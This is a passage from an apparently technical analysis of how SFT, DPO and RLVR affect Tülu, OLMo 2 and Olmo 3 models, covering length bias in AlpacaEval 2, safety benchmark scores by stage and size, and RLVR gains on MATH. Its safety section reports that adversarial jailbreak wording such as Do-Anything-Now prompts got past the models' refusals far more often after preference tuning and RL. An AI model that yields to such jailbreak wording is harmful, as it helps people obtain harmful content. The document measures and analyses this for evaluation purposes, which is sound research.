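| 70B | 8.33 | 6.96 | 84% |

Matching lengths removes about 1.4 or 1.5 points of the gain at each size, leaving most of it. The larger models still gain more points, but as odds ratios the length-matched gains rise only slightly with model size, from 1.6 to 1.7 to 1.8. The trend is also uncertain. The 70B gain is 3.8 points larger than the 7B gain, with a 95% interval of about ±4.3, calculated by treating each verdict as a win or a loss and the checkpoints' results as uncorrelated.

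This method also has a weakness, because an SFT answer and a longer DPO answer to the same prompt may be compared with different references, and GPT-4 may write better at some prescribed lengths than at others. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that forcing an answer to a given length can change its quality. Still, their result makes it unlikely that length alone produced Tülu 2's chat gains.

### The length-controlled win rate

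AlpacaEval 2 handles length statistically. Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdict from the model, the prompt and the difference in length. In simplified notation, the predicted probability of a win is

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\!\left(a_m + \phi_m \tanh\!\left(\frac{\ell_m-\ell_b}{s}\right) + c_m\gamma_x\right)$$

where $a_m$ measures the model's strength relative to the baseline, GPT-4 Turbo. The lengths of the two answers are $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the length differences. The coefficient $\phi_m$ measures how much length matters for this model's results. The last term adjusts for the difficulty of the prompt, $\gamma_x$. The tanh function flattens out, so each further increase in length has less effect. To get the length-controlled win rate, one sets the length term to zero and averages the predictions over all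 prompts.

Suppose the model and prompt terms add up to −1 and $\phi_m$ is 0.8. An answer one standard deviation shorter than the baseline's has a 16.7% chance of winning. If it is only half a standard deviation shorter, the chance rises to 20.3%. Without the length term, the prediction is 26.9% for both answers, so a model gains nothing from the extra length alone.

Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by asking models to be as concise or as detailed as possible:

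| Model | Concise: raw | Concise: controlled | Standard: raw | Standard: controlled | Detailed: raw | Detailed: controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0 | 4.5 | 2.6 | 5.9 | 2.9 | 6.8 |

Verbosity could distort a comparison of raw win rates between model sizes. Asking for detail raised GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate by 14.3 points but that of the much weaker Alpaca 7B by only 0.3. The odds ratios also differ, at 1.8 and 1.1. If longer answers help strong models more, a stage that lengthens answers equally at every size could still appear to improve the larger models more. The comparison between these two models is rough, because the same request may not lengthen every model's answers by the same amount.

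Length control removes most of this sensitivity for GPT-4 Turbo but less of it for the others. Claude 2.1's controlled score still ranges from 18.2 to 30.3. Some of that range may reflect real differences in quality, since very short answers can omit useful information. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* likewise found that the controlled win rate of an 8B Llama 3 model varied from 23% to 29% depending on the length instructions. That range is wider than the differences between model sizes in Tülu 3, where DPO gains on this measure range from 19.4 to 23.3 points.

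The regression also needs examples of both long and short answers from each model. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) notes that AlpacaEval does not check for this. If a model nearly always writes less than GPT-4 Turbo, its predicted win rate at equal length is an extrapolation. This problem may affect SFT checkpoints that write short answers more than the DPO checkpoints that follow them, and any error in the SFT score changes the calculated DPO gain by the same amount.

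Hu and colleagues make a broader criticism, that the length-controlled win rate can differ from human judgement. When they asked GPT-4 for concise answers, people preferred these to its ordinary answers in 10.8% of comparisons. The judge's raw win rate for the concise answers was 16.0%, and the length-controlled rate was 35.2%. But the controlled rate estimates how the answers would fare at equal length, so it should differ from people's verdicts on answers of unequal length. It does rank models well. Dubois and colleagues found that length control raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98.

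### Tülu 3 and OLMo 2

Lambert and colleagues trained Tülu 3 with length-normalized DPO and scored it with the length-controlled win rate. Neither method removes a judge's bias toward long answers from the preference pairs, so the models could still have learned to write long answers, and the length-controlled score would largely hide this.

The AlpacaEval 2 scores for Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 therefore don't show how long the models' answers are. After DPO, Tülu 3 70B and 405B have almost identical length-controlled win rates, but one could write much longer answers than the other. Measuring length is easier than judging quality, because it requires only generating answers from the public checkpoints and counting the words. Comparing the SFT and DPO checkpoints at every size would show whether DPO adds roughly the same number of words at each size, as it did in Tülu 2 by Hu and colleagues' count,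 or whether that pattern disappears under the length-normalized loss.

### Length during reinforcement learning

RLVR gives a correct answer the same reward regardless of its length. Longer working can still increase the expected reward if it makes a correct answer more likely. Lambert and colleagues set a maximum response length and penalised answers that did not finish, which discourages the model from writing past the limit.

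The KL penalty adds a weaker pressure towards short answers, because it grows with the number of tokens. Suppose the trained model diverges from the DPO checkpoint by an average of 0.01 per token. The total divergence is then 2 for a 200-token answer and 8 for an 800-token answer. With $\beta = 0.05$, the penalties are 0.1 and 0.4, which are small compared with a reward of 10. If writing the longer answer raises the model's chance of solving a problem by 5 percentage points, its expected reward rises by 0.5, more than the extra penalty of 0.3.

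Response-length curves from RLVR need to be interpreted differently from the AlpacaEval figures because they track answers to the training prompts, some of which specify a length. The curve could rise because the model shows more of its working, or fall because it has learned to finish before the length limit. Neither change would be strong evidence about response length in ordinary conversation. Measuring the effect on chat would require comparing the DPO and RLVR checkpoints on the same open-ended prompts.

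### Concise preference data in Olmo 3

Ettinger and colleagues adjusted the preference data for the Olmo 3 Instruct models to favour concise answers. This changes what the model learns from DPO, whereas length control changes only how its answers are scored on the test. If answers become only slightly longer after DPO, or become shorter, that would partly reflect Ai2's choice of data.

Ai2 lists the same Instruct preference dataset for the 7B and 32B models, so comparing them could help test whether DPO's effect on response length varies with model size. If DPO shortens their answers by similar amounts, that would fit the pattern in Tülu 2, where DPO lengthened answers by a nearly constant amount across sizes. The Think models need separate length counts for the chain of reasoning and the final answer, because a training stage could lengthen one while shortening the other. Their preference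 pairs also contrast responses from Qwen3 32B with responses from Qwen3 0.6B, so DPO learns from any consistent difference in length between those two models.

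## Safety scores by training stage and model size

DPO lowered the safety score at every size of Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, and RLVR lowered it again in six of those seven models. The total drop was smaller in larger Tülu 3 models, but in OLMo 2 it was smallest at 7B and largest at 32B. In the Olmo 3 Think models, the score rose after both stages.

### What the score measures

Lambert and colleagues average scores on six existing tests. In the table, an adversarial prompt is one worded to get past a model's refusals.

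| Test | Prompts | Correct behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 321 | Refuse harmful requests |
| WildGuardTest | 1,725 | Refuse harmful requests (45% of the prompts are adversarial) |
| JailbreakTrigger | 400 | Refuse adversarial harmful requests |
| Do-Anything-Now | 300 | Refuse HarmBench requests in adversarial wording |
| WildJailbreakTest | 2,210 | Refuse 2,000 adversarial harmful requests, answer 210 harmless ones in similar wording |
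| XSTest | 450 | Refuse 200 unsafe requests, answer 250 safe ones that look unsafe |

A safe XSTest prompt might, for example, use the word "kill" about a computer program.

WildGuard, a language model that moderates conversations, labels each answer as a refusal or as compliance. The score on a test is the percentage of answers with the correct label, and the average weights the six tests equally, regardless of how many prompts each has. The labels don't measure how much harm an answer could do. Responding to a harmful request with a warning and a few general facts may count as the same failure as fully assisting with it. Changes in style could also affect the labels, because a long, hedged answer is probably harder to classify than a one-line refusal, and DPO tends to lengthen answers.

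Most of the prompts call for a refusal, so a model that refused everything would do well. It would score 100 on four of the tests and 44.4 on XSTest. On WildJailbreakTest it would score 50 if the harmful and harmless parts are weighted equally, or 90.5 if every prompt is. Its average would be 82.4 or 89.2, close to the finished Tülu 3 models' 85.5 to 88.3. The average can therefore fall even as a model changes in a way many users would welcome, such as refusing fewer harmless requests.

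Even XSTest, which tests both whether a model refuses unsafe requests and whether it answers safe ones, can give the same overall score when a model gets better at one and worse at the other. A model that refuses 195 of the unsafe requests and answers 215 of the safe ones scores 91.1%, the same as a model that refuses 180 and answers 230.

The score is also less independent of the training data than most of Ai2's other scores. The SFT data includes prompts from WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, which are also the sources of two of the six tests. Lambert and colleagues removed training prompts that overlapped with the tests, but the remaining prompts are similar to those in the tests. They set aside unseen tests for every other skill they targeted, but not for safety.

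### Toxic output in Tülu 2

For Tülu 2, the closest measure is the percentage of toxic replies on ToxiGen, from Ivison and colleagues:

| Model | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 base | 77.3 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
| Tülu 2 after SFT | 7.0 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| Tülu 2 after DPO | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| SFT on the older Tülu 1 data | 39.9 | 18.7 | 0.0 |

DPO cut the share of toxic replies by 6.5 percentage points at 7B, 0.6 at 13B and 0.3 at 70B. The drops were smaller in the larger models mostly because few of their replies were still toxic after SFT (only 0.5% at 70B). DPO removed 93% of the remaining toxic replies at 7B, 35% at 13B and 60% at 70B, so the proportional reduction shows no trend with size. Because the two scores behind the 70B figure are rounded to a tenth of a point, the true reduction could be anywhere from 44% to 73%.

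Size made a clearer difference at the SFT stage. The larger base models were no less toxic than the smallest one, but after SFT, larger models gave fewer toxic replies with both the old and the new data.

Low toxicity after DPO also seems to depend on the model's earlier training. Zephyr-Beta used the same DPO recipe as Tülu 2, including the UltraFeedback data, but a different base model and different SFT data, and it still gave toxic replies to 64.0% of the prompts.

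ToxiGen counts a refusal as a non-toxic reply, so its scores can't show whether DPO made Tülu 2 refuse more often or write less toxic text. Ivison and colleagues left the question of how DPO affects refusals for future work.

### Scores after each stage in Tülu 3 and OLMo 2

The changes from the previous stage are in parentheses.

| Model | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 93.1 | 87.2 (−5.9) | 85.5 (−1.7) | −7.6 |
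| Tülu 3 70B | 94.4 | 89.0 (−5.4) | 88.3 (−0.7) | −6.1 |
| Tülu 3 405B | 87.7 | 85.5 (−2.2) | 86.7 (+1.2) | −1.0 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 93.2 | 89.9 (−3.3) | 87.6 (−2.3) | −5.6 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 94.6 | 93.7 (−0.9) | 93.3 (−0.4) | −1.3 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 94.3 | 90.3 (−4.0) | 89.7 (−0.6) | −4.6 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 93.8 | 91.9 (−1.9) | 85.9 (−6.0) | −7.9 |

In Tülu 3, the average failure rate rose by a factor of 2.1 at both sizes, from 6.9% to 14.5% at 8B and from 5.6% to 11.7% at 70B.

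The 405B model's safety score fell much less, mainly because it was 5 to 7 points lower than the others' after SFT and all three models finished within three points of each other. The low SFT score is hard to explain, since the three models trained on the same SFT data. The 405B model's doubled batch size halved the number of SFT updates, which might have trained refusals less thoroughly, but this is a guess.

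If the checkpoints' results are uncorrelated, the change in safety score after DPO has a 95% interval of about ±1.5 points at 8B and 70B from the choice of test prompts. Scores fell by far more than that at both sizes. For RLVR, the interval is about ±1.7 points at 8B. None of the three RLVR changes in Tülu 3 clearly exceeds that, so the rise at 405B and the drop at 8B could both be due to chance.

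In OLMo 2, safety score losses show no consistent trend with model size. The total loss ranges from 1.3 to 7.9 points, which starting scores can't explain because the four models started within 1.4 points of each other. The 13B model lost the most from DPO, while the 32B model lost the most from RLVR. The 32B model lost three times as much from RLVR as from DPO, and its RLVR loss is too large to be explained by the choice of prompts.

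Differences in DPO learning rate don't explain these losses well. Among the OLMo 2 models, the 32B had the highest listed rate and lost 1.9 points, while the 13B had the lowest and lost 4.0. In Tülu 3, the 70B model lost almost as much as the 8B model, though its learning rate was less than half as high.

### Where the refusals disappeared

Lambert and colleagues break down the Tülu 3 scores by test at 8B and 70B:

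| Test | 8B SFT | 8B DPO | 8B RLVR | 70B SFT | 70B DPO | 70B RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 98.4 | 94.4 | 94.7 | 98.8 | 97.8 | 97.8 |
| WildGuardTest | 99.2 | 98.9 | 98.5 | 99.1 | 99.2 | 98.9 |
| JailbreakTrigger | 95.8 | 87.0 | 85.5 | 95.3 | 87.0 | 86.7 |
| Do-Anything-Now | 88.3 | 69.7 | 62.0 | 93.7 | 69.0 | 67.7 |
| WildJailbreakTest | 86.7 | 81.1 | 78.8 | 88.6 | 86.3 | 86.2 |
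| XSTest | 90.4 | 92.4 | 93.3 | 91.1 | 94.9 | 92.4 |

The Do-Anything-Now score fell by 26 points at both sizes, which accounts for 57% of the drop in the average at 8B and 70% at 70B. The average of the other five tests fell by 3.9 points at 8B and 2.2 at 70B. The 70B model lost less on these five mainly because its scores fell less on WildJailbreakTest (2.4 points, against 7.9 at 8B) and HarmBench (1.0 against 3.7).

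Do-Anything-Now reuses harmful requests from HarmBench, so comparing the two tests gives a rough measure of the effect of adversarial wording. After SFT, the 8B model refused 98.4% of the HarmBench requests and 88.3% of the adversarial versions, a gap of 10 points. After RLVR, the gap was 33 points. The 70B model's gap grew from 5 points to 30 over the same stages. Both models still refused nearly all of the plainly worded requests after RLVR, so they had mostly kept the ability to recognise them as harmful, but adversarial wording got past their refusals much more often than before.

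The small HarmBench loss at 8B comes mainly from misinformation requests instead. The SFT model refused all of them, and the finished model refused 79.6%. Those percentages fit a set of 54 prompts, in which case the finished model refused 11 fewer, out of a net drop of 12 refusals on the whole test. Later training may have affected this category most because a request for a misleading article resembles an ordinary writing request.

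XSTest scores rose from SFT to the end of training at both sizes, by 2.9 points at 8B and 1.3 at 70B. The most likely reason is that the models answered more of the safe prompts, since they refused fewer harmful requests on most of the other tests. But the published scores don't separate safe prompts from unsafe ones, and with 450 prompts both increases are within the margin of error. At 70B, the score rose by 3.8 points after DPO, slightly more than chance would easily explain, and then fell by 2.5 after RLVR.

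Adversarial wording therefore contributes far more to the published decline in safety scores than any tradeoff with answering harmless requests. The models refused about 79 fewer of the 300 Do-Anything-Now prompts at 8B and 78 fewer at 70B. Even if the whole rise on XSTest came from safe prompts, it would amount to about 13 more correct answers at 8B and 6 at 70B.

### Olmo 3

Ettinger and colleagues report safety scores for the Think models that move in the opposite direction:

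| Model | SFT | DPO | RL | Longer RL (Olmo 3.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 65.8 | 67.7 (+1.9) | 70.7 (+3.0) | |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | 64.8 | 65.3 (+0.5) | 68.8 (+3.5) | 83.6 (+14.8) |

Olmo 3's safety scores may not be comparable with those of the earlier models, because Ai2 revised its test suite and settings. Ai2 now samples the models' answers with some randomness, whereas for Tülu 3 it always took the most likely next token. It also removes the models' chain of reasoning before scoring the answer.

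The low safety scores after SFT may also be partly real. Safety prompts make up about 4% of the Olmo 3 Think SFT data, compared with 12% in Tülu 3. Ai2 generated the answers with DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, whereas many of Tülu 3's safety answers came from GPT-4o. A 32B model trained on R1's answers scores 63.6 in the same comparison, close to both Olmo SFT checkpoints. This is consistent with SFT passing on R1's safety behavior, but Ettinger and colleagues' scores don't isolate that effect.

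The length of reinforcement learning matters more here than model size. The first 32B release stopped after 750 steps, and Olmo 3.1 continued the run to 2,300. The extra training raised the safety score by 14.8 points, while the 7B model gained 4.9 points in total and the first 32B release gained 4.0. Comparing only the finished 7B and 3.1 32B models would show a 13-point advantage for the larger one, though it started a point behind. A breakdown by test would show whether the longer run taught the model to resist adversarial wording or to refuse more in general.

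### Possible causes of the decline

Lambert and colleagues tested how much the high SFT scores depend on examples of refusals. Their SFT data contains 110,983 prompts on safety and on other requests that a model should decline. Retraining the 8B model without the safety data lowered its safety score from 93.1 to 74.7, with little change in most other skills. Removing only the WildChat conversations raised the score to 95.2, so ordinary chat data may weaken refusals slightly, though each result comes from one run.

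Lambert and colleagues list 63,695 safety prompts among the prompts for preference tuning with DPO, 15% of the total, although not every prompt went into every mixture. Their presence makes it less likely that later stages weaken what the earlier safety examples taught simply by training on other things, which would otherwise be a reasonable inference.

The way the judge rated the answers could be a larger problem, because GPT-4o's four criteria did not include harmlessness. In a hypothetical case, GPT-4o might give a refusal 2 each for helpfulness and instruction following and 5 each for honesty and truthfulness, and give a harmful but competent answer 5, 5, 4 and 4. The harmful answer would have the higher mean (4.5 against 3.5) and become the chosen one, so DPO would train the model to comply. However, GPT-4o may well rate a refusal of a harmful request as helpful. Safety scores ranged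 only from 61.6 to 62.8 in the trial of five judges, but that trial did not compare rating criteria.

This could also explain why the losses are concentrated in adversarial prompts. DPO can favour compliance only if at least one of the sampled answers complies. The models that wrote answers for Tülu 3 included Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. Both refuse 83% to 86% of the prompts on HarmBench and WildGuardTest, but only 45% and 62% on Do-Anything-Now. Adversarial safety prompts would therefore have produced more harmful answers for the judge to choose. This is also an inference, but anyone could test it by counting how often the chosen answer in the public preference pairs complies with a harmful request that the rejected one refuses.

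Olmo 3 Think fits this account, because no judge ranked its preference pairs and its safety score rose slightly after DPO. But preference tuning may instead move a model's refusals towards those of the models that wrote its chosen answers. That would lower a safety score that starts at 93 and raise one that starts at 65, with or without a judge. Qwen3 32B, which wrote Olmo 3 Think's chosen answers, scores 69.0 on safety, a few points above both Olmo SFT checkpoints. In the Tülu 3 pool, most of the models for which Lambert and colleagues publish scores scored well below the Tülu 3 SFT checkpoints.

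RLVR has no reward for refusing, and its KL penalty applies only to answers to the mathematics and instruction-following prompts used in training. A model could therefore come to refuse less often without increasing the penalty. Rewarding a model for following instructions exactly might also make it more compliant in general. The 405B model, which trained on mathematics alone at this stage, is the only one of the seven whose score rose, though the rise may be due to chance.

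Ettinger and colleagues' results are evidence against the stronger versions of both ideas. They dropped the KL penalty and kept the instruction-following prompts, and the safety score still rose. They also added general chat prompts and used a language model to score the quality of each answer. This scoring could have rewarded sensible refusals, but they didn't test its effect on safety separately.

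The choice of algorithm may be one reason OLMo 2 32B lost so many safety points during RLVR. Ai2 trained the 1B and 32B OLMo 2 models with GRPO, and they lost 2.3 and 6.0 points at this stage, more than any of the five models in the two ladders trained with PPO. But these two models also used the revised SFT data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the algorithm. Safety scores also didn't always fall in the Olmo 3 Think models, which Ai2 trained with a modified version of GRPO. Running PPO and GRPO from the same 32B DPO checkpoint, with the same prompts, would separate the effect of the algorithm from those of size and SFT data.

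## Reinforcement learning gains by model size and the 405B result

In January 2025, Ai2 reported that RLVR had raised MATH scores more at 405B than at 70B or 8B, and noted that the report on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, had a similar finding. The published scores support Ai2's comparison. However, the 405B model was the only one of the three trained solely on MATH problems during RLVR, and nearly half of its gain recovered points it had lost during DPO. In OLMo 2, the smallest model gained the most from RLVR.

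### MATH scores at 8B, 70B and 405B

| Size | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR | RLVR gain | Gain from SFT to RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 | +1.7 | +12.2 |
| 70B | 53.7 | 62.3 | 63.0 | +0.7 | +9.3 |
| 405B | 63.4 | 59.9 | 67.3 | +7.4 | +3.9 |

Each RLVR gain has a 95% interval of about ±1.9 points if the two checkpoints' results are uncorrelated, and ±1.4 if the correlation is 0.5. The 405B gain is far outside either interval. The 8B gain is outside only the narrower one, and the 70B gain is indistinguishable from zero. (These intervals are approximate, because Lambert and colleagues average the scores for the separate subjects in MATH instead of counting all 5,000 problems equally. They also leave out variation between training runs.)

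The 405B gain exceeds the 8B gain by 5.7 points and the 70B gain by 6.7, with an interval of ±2.7 on each difference. The 1-point difference between 8B and 70B could easily be due to chance. RLVR therefore produced a large gain at 405B and small gains at 8B and 70B, rather than a gain that rose steadily with size.

Changing the measure doesn't alter this result:

| Size | Errors removed by RLVR | Odds ratio, RLVR | Errors removed, SFT to RLVR | Odds ratio, SFT to RLVR |
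|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 3% | 1.07 | 18% | 1.69 |
| 70B | 2% | 1.03 | 20% | 1.47 |
| 405B | 18% | 1.38 | 11% | 1.19 |

By every measure of improvement, RLVR helped the 405B model more than the other models, but DPO and RLVR together helped it the least. DPO had lowered its score by 3.5 points from the SFT level, so 47% of its 7.4-point gain from RLVR only made up for that loss.

Arguably, only the remaining 3.9 points should count in favour of the claim. That is still 3.2 points more than the whole RLVR gain at 70B and 2.2 more than at 8B, again with intervals of about ±2.7. On this count, the evidence that RLVR helped the 405B model more than the 8B model is weak.

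### Other tests in Tülu 3

Each cell gives the RLVR gain in points, with the score before RLVR in parentheses.

| Test | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | +1.7 (42.0) | +0.7 (62.3) | +7.4 (59.9) |
| GSM8K | +3.3 (84.3) | 0.0 (93.5) | +1.3 (94.2) |
| IFEval | +1.3 (81.1) | +0.6 (82.6) | +1.0 (85.0) |
| AlpacaEval 2 | +1.0 (33.5) | +0.2 (49.6) | +1.6 (49.8) |
| MMLU | −0.5 (68.7) | −0.2 (83.3) | +0.4 (86.6) |
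| BigBenchHard | +0.3 (68.7) | +0.2 (84.8) | −0.2 (88.8) |
| PopQA | −0.2 (29.3) | +0.2 (46.3) | +0.1 (55.4) |
| HumanEval | 0.0 (83.9) | 0.0 (92.4) | −1.3 (97.2) |
| HumanEval+ | +0.6 (78.6) | −0.4 (88.4) | −1.0 (93.9) |
| TruthfulQA | −1.1 (56.1) | −0.3 (67.9) | Not reported |
| DROP | +0.1 (62.5) | +0.2 (74.1) | Not reported |

The 405B result is specific to MATH. Across the ten tests shared by all three sizes, including safety, RLVR raised the average score by 0.6 points at 8B, 0.1 at 70B and 1.1 at 405B. Without MATH, the average gains are 0.5, 0.0 and 0.3 points.

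The 8B model gained the most on GSM8K, where it had the most room to improve. Its 3.3-point gain is slightly larger than the margin of error from the choice of questions (±2.6 points). The 405B model gained 1.3 points on GSM8K and 1.0 on IFEval without training on either type of prompt at this stage. Both gains are within the margin of error, so they are poor evidence that its mathematics training carried over to other skills.

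An unseen mathematics test would be more informative. Scores on one such test, DeepMind Mathematics, rose by 2.4 points at 8B and 0.4 at 70B during RLVR, but Lambert and colleagues give no 405B scores on their unseen tests. The largest MATH gain, at 405B, therefore has no such check, even though they found that their development process had overfitted to MATH.

### Differences between the three runs

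| Setting | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | GSM8K, MATH and checkable instructions | Same as 8B | MATH only |
| Learning rate | $3\times10^{-7}$ | $1\times10^{-7}$ | $1\times10^{-7}$ |
| Episodes per batch | 224 | 640 | 1,856 |
| Updates per batch | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Longest answer, in tokens | 2,048 | 2,048 | 1,024 |
| Planned episodes | 100,000 | 400,000 | 300,000 |
| KL coefficient $\beta$ | 0.05 | 0.07 or 0.7 | 0.05 |
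| Checkpoint released | Chosen from one every 100 steps | Chosen from one every 40 steps | Last one saved, about step 75 |

Here a step is one batch of episodes. The 405B run stopped less than halfway through its planned episodes because Lambert and colleagues ran out of compute.

The choice of checkpoint slightly strengthens Ai2's claim. Ai2 picked the 8B checkpoint for its MATH and IFEval scores, which probably inflated the 8B model's gains, whereas at 405B the last saved checkpoint was the only candidate. However, the released 8B model was a compromise between skills, while the reward at 405B depended on MATH alone. Some 8B runs reached 89.4% on GSM8K and 84.8% on IFEval, above the released model's 87.6% and 82.4%, but tended to do worse on other tests.

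The value model, which predicts rewards during PPO, was probably 8B in all three runs, because Ai2's release lists the same 8B reward model as its starting point at every policy size. The 405B policy would then be about fifty times larger than its value model, and the 8B policy would be the same size as its own. A small value model might predict a large model's success less accurately, which would tend to hold back the 405B run.

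### How much MATH practice each model had

The number of MATH episodes is roughly the total number of episodes times MATH's share of the prompts. The mixed set has 29,946 prompts: 7,473 from GSM8K, 7,500 from MATH and 14,973 with checkable instructions. MATH's share is therefore 25%.

| Size | Total episodes | MATH share | MATH episodes | Times per MATH problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | At most 100,000 | 25% | At most 25,000 | 3 |
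| 70B | At most 400,000 | 25% | At most 100,000 | 13 |
| 405B | 75 × 1,856 = 139,200 | 100% | About 139,000 | 19 |

This estimate assumes that training used all prompts equally often and that the batch size counts individual answers. The 8B and 70B figures are upper limits, because Lambert and colleagues released checkpoints from before the end of those runs. The 405B figure assumes that the released checkpoint comes from step 75, which fits the reported timings. Each step took about 550 seconds to generate answers, 25 to copy the new weights and 1,500 to train. If these ran one after another, 75 steps would take about 43 hours, close to the 46 hours reported for the run.

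On these assumptions, the 405B model had at least five and a half times as much MATH training as the 8B model, which alone could explain its larger gain. The amount of training explains the difference from the 70B model less well, because the 405B model's MATH score rose by more than 5 points in the first 25 steps. By then it had trained on about 46,000 episodes, less than half the upper limit for the 70B model. The amount of training alone could account for the difference only if the 70B model was a checkpoint from early in its run.

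### A fast gain from a small update

The 405B run also made very few updates. The crude measure of parameter movement used earlier for DPO, the number of updates times the peak learning rate, gives these upper limits for RLVR:

- 8B: $1{,}786 \times 3\times10^{-7} \approx 5.4\times10^{-4}$
- 70B: $2{,}500 \times 1\times10^{-7} = 2.5\times10^{-4}$
- 405B: $75 \times 1\times10^{-7} = 7.5\times10^{-6}$

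By this measure, RLVR could move the 405B model's parameters only about a seventieth as far as the 8B model's, but the gain was more than four times as large. A larger network may respond more to the same movement per parameter. Even so, such a small update seems more likely to have changed how the model used its existing abilities than to have taught it much new mathematics.

Formatting may explain some of the lost score. The RLVR prompts include worked examples like those in the MATH test, and the reward program extracts the final answer by the same rules as the test. Lambert and colleagues found that extracting answers more flexibly could raise a model's MATH score by up to 10 points. If DPO made the 405B model less consistent in how it presented final answers, RLVR would reward it for presenting them properly again, and the score could recover within a few updates.

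This is a guess, but it is easy to test with the public checkpoints by counting how many of the DPO checkpoint's "wrong" answers contain the right result in a form that the program misses. If many do, part of the 7.4-point gain comes from better formatting, but if few do, the gain is better evidence of improved problem solving.

Lambert and colleagues say that MATH performance had not levelled off when they stopped, so a longer run might have improved it further. But if more than 5 of the 7.4 points came in the first 25 steps, the next 50 steps added less than 2.4, and the gain per step fell from over 0.2 points to under 0.05. The score was probably still rising at the end, but much more slowly than in the first 25 steps.

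### Why the 70B model barely moved

The 70B model stayed very close to its DPO checkpoint, with a KL divergence well below 1 throughout the run. This surprised Lambert and colleagues, who attribute it to the low learning rate. When they tried a higher rate in early experiments, the KL divergence sometimes shot up at the start, and average scores then fell noticeably.

The low learning rate can't be the whole explanation for the small MATH gain, because the 405B run used the same rate and made far fewer updates. The 70B model also had room to improve on MATH, since Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct, which is similar in size but built on a different base model, scores 75.9%, almost 13 points above Tülu 3 70B. On GSM8K, the 70B model already scored 93.5%, so a ceiling is a reasonable explanation there.

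The strength of the KL penalty, $\beta$, is another possible cause, but the paper gives two values for the 70B run, 0.7 in the text and 0.07 in the caption to the table of settings. The lower value seems more likely, since the other $\beta$ values that Lambert and colleagues mention for RLVR all lie between 0.001 and 0.15. The caption is not fully reliable, though, because it also gives the warmup ratio as 0.07, while the text gives 0.1.

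A tenfold difference in $\beta$ could matter in practice. With a reward of 10 for a correct answer, a KL divergence of 0.5 lowers the training objective as much as a drop in success rate of 0.35 percentage points at $\beta = 0.07$, or 3.5 points at $\beta = 0.7$. Much of the drift during training changes wording without making answers more correct, and the higher coefficient would suppress that drift along with any useful changes.

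In principle, however, a large gain needs very little divergence. If a model's average success rate rises from $p$ to $q$, the KL divergence must be at least

$$q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

Raising the 70B model's success rate from 62.3% to 69.7%, a gain as large as the 405B model's, requires a divergence of only 0.012. At $\beta = 0.7$, this would add 0.74 in reward and incur a penalty of less than 0.01. Such a gain is compatible with either printed coefficient and with a divergence "well below 1". The low divergence does suggest that the run changed the model little. The small gain at 70B may therefore reflect that run's settings more than what RLVR can do for a 70B model.

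### Two accounts of the MATH-only data

In its two accounts, Ai2 gives different reasons for training the 405B model on MATH alone. In the announcement, Ai2 writes that MATH data alone worked better for larger models, while smaller ones benefit from more diverse data. It hypothesizes that larger models are better suited to complex tasks that require specialized data.

In the paper, Lambert and colleagues explain that they kept only the MATH prompts. They removed the GSM8K prompts because the model had already saturated that test after SFT and DPO, and the instruction prompts because they "did not help much" in initial runs.

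The two accounts are compatible, but the paper's reasons don't depend on a general difference between large and small models. A model of any size has little room to improve on a test where it already scores 94.2%. Neither account includes scores from the initial runs, and the 70B model used the mixed prompts, so the announcement's statement about "larger models" in general depends on unpublished experiments.

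The choice of data makes Ai2's claim harder to interpret as an effect of size. Changing the data is appropriate in a comparison where the developer retunes the recipe for each model, but the 8B and 70B models did not get the same chance to specialize. Lambert and colleagues trained an 8B model on MATH alone, but from an experimental DPO checkpoint rather than the final one. Training on MATH alone from the final 8B and 70B checkpoints would be a much fairer comparison. The final 8B run took 65 hours on eight processors, so the experiment would need little compute at that size.

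### RLVR gains in OLMo 2

| Test | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | +6.6 (14.1) | +2.2 (30.3) | +4.0 (35.2) | +2.9 (46.8) |
| GSM8K | +9.3 (59.0) | +2.5 (82.6) | +5.1 (82.3) | +1.9 (85.7) |
| IFEval | +3.0 (67.1) | −0.7 (73.0) | +2.4 (80.2) | +1.8 (83.8) |
| AlpacaEval 2 | −0.4 (9.5) | +1.2 (27.9) | +1.2 (38.3) | −1.3 (44.1) |
| BigBenchHard | +2.0 (33.0) | +0.3 (51.1) | +1.6 (61.4) | +0.4 (70.2) |
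| TruthfulQA | +2.3 (46.4) | +0.5 (56.0) | +0.4 (63.9) | −0.3 (73.5) |
| MMLU | +0.1 (39.9) | +0.5 (60.8) | +0.6 (67.9) | −0.7 (78.0) |
| DROP | +0.1 (34.5) | +0.3 (60.2) | 0.0 (71.5) | +0.5 (77.5) |
| PopQA | +0.6 (12.3) | −0.3 (23.5) | −0.2 (29.0) | +1.1 (36.4) |
| Average of these nine | +2.6 | +0.7 | +1.7 | +0.7 |

All four MATH gains are larger than the choice of questions would explain, but they don't increase with model size. The 1B model gained most in points, in the share of errors removed (8%, against 3% to 6% for the others) and in the odds of a correct answer (a ratio of 1.6, against 1.1 or 1.2). It also had the largest average gain across the tests. At 32B, a fall in the safety score cancelled the gains on the other tests, so the average that Walsh and colleagues publish did not change.

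The training runs again differed in more than size:

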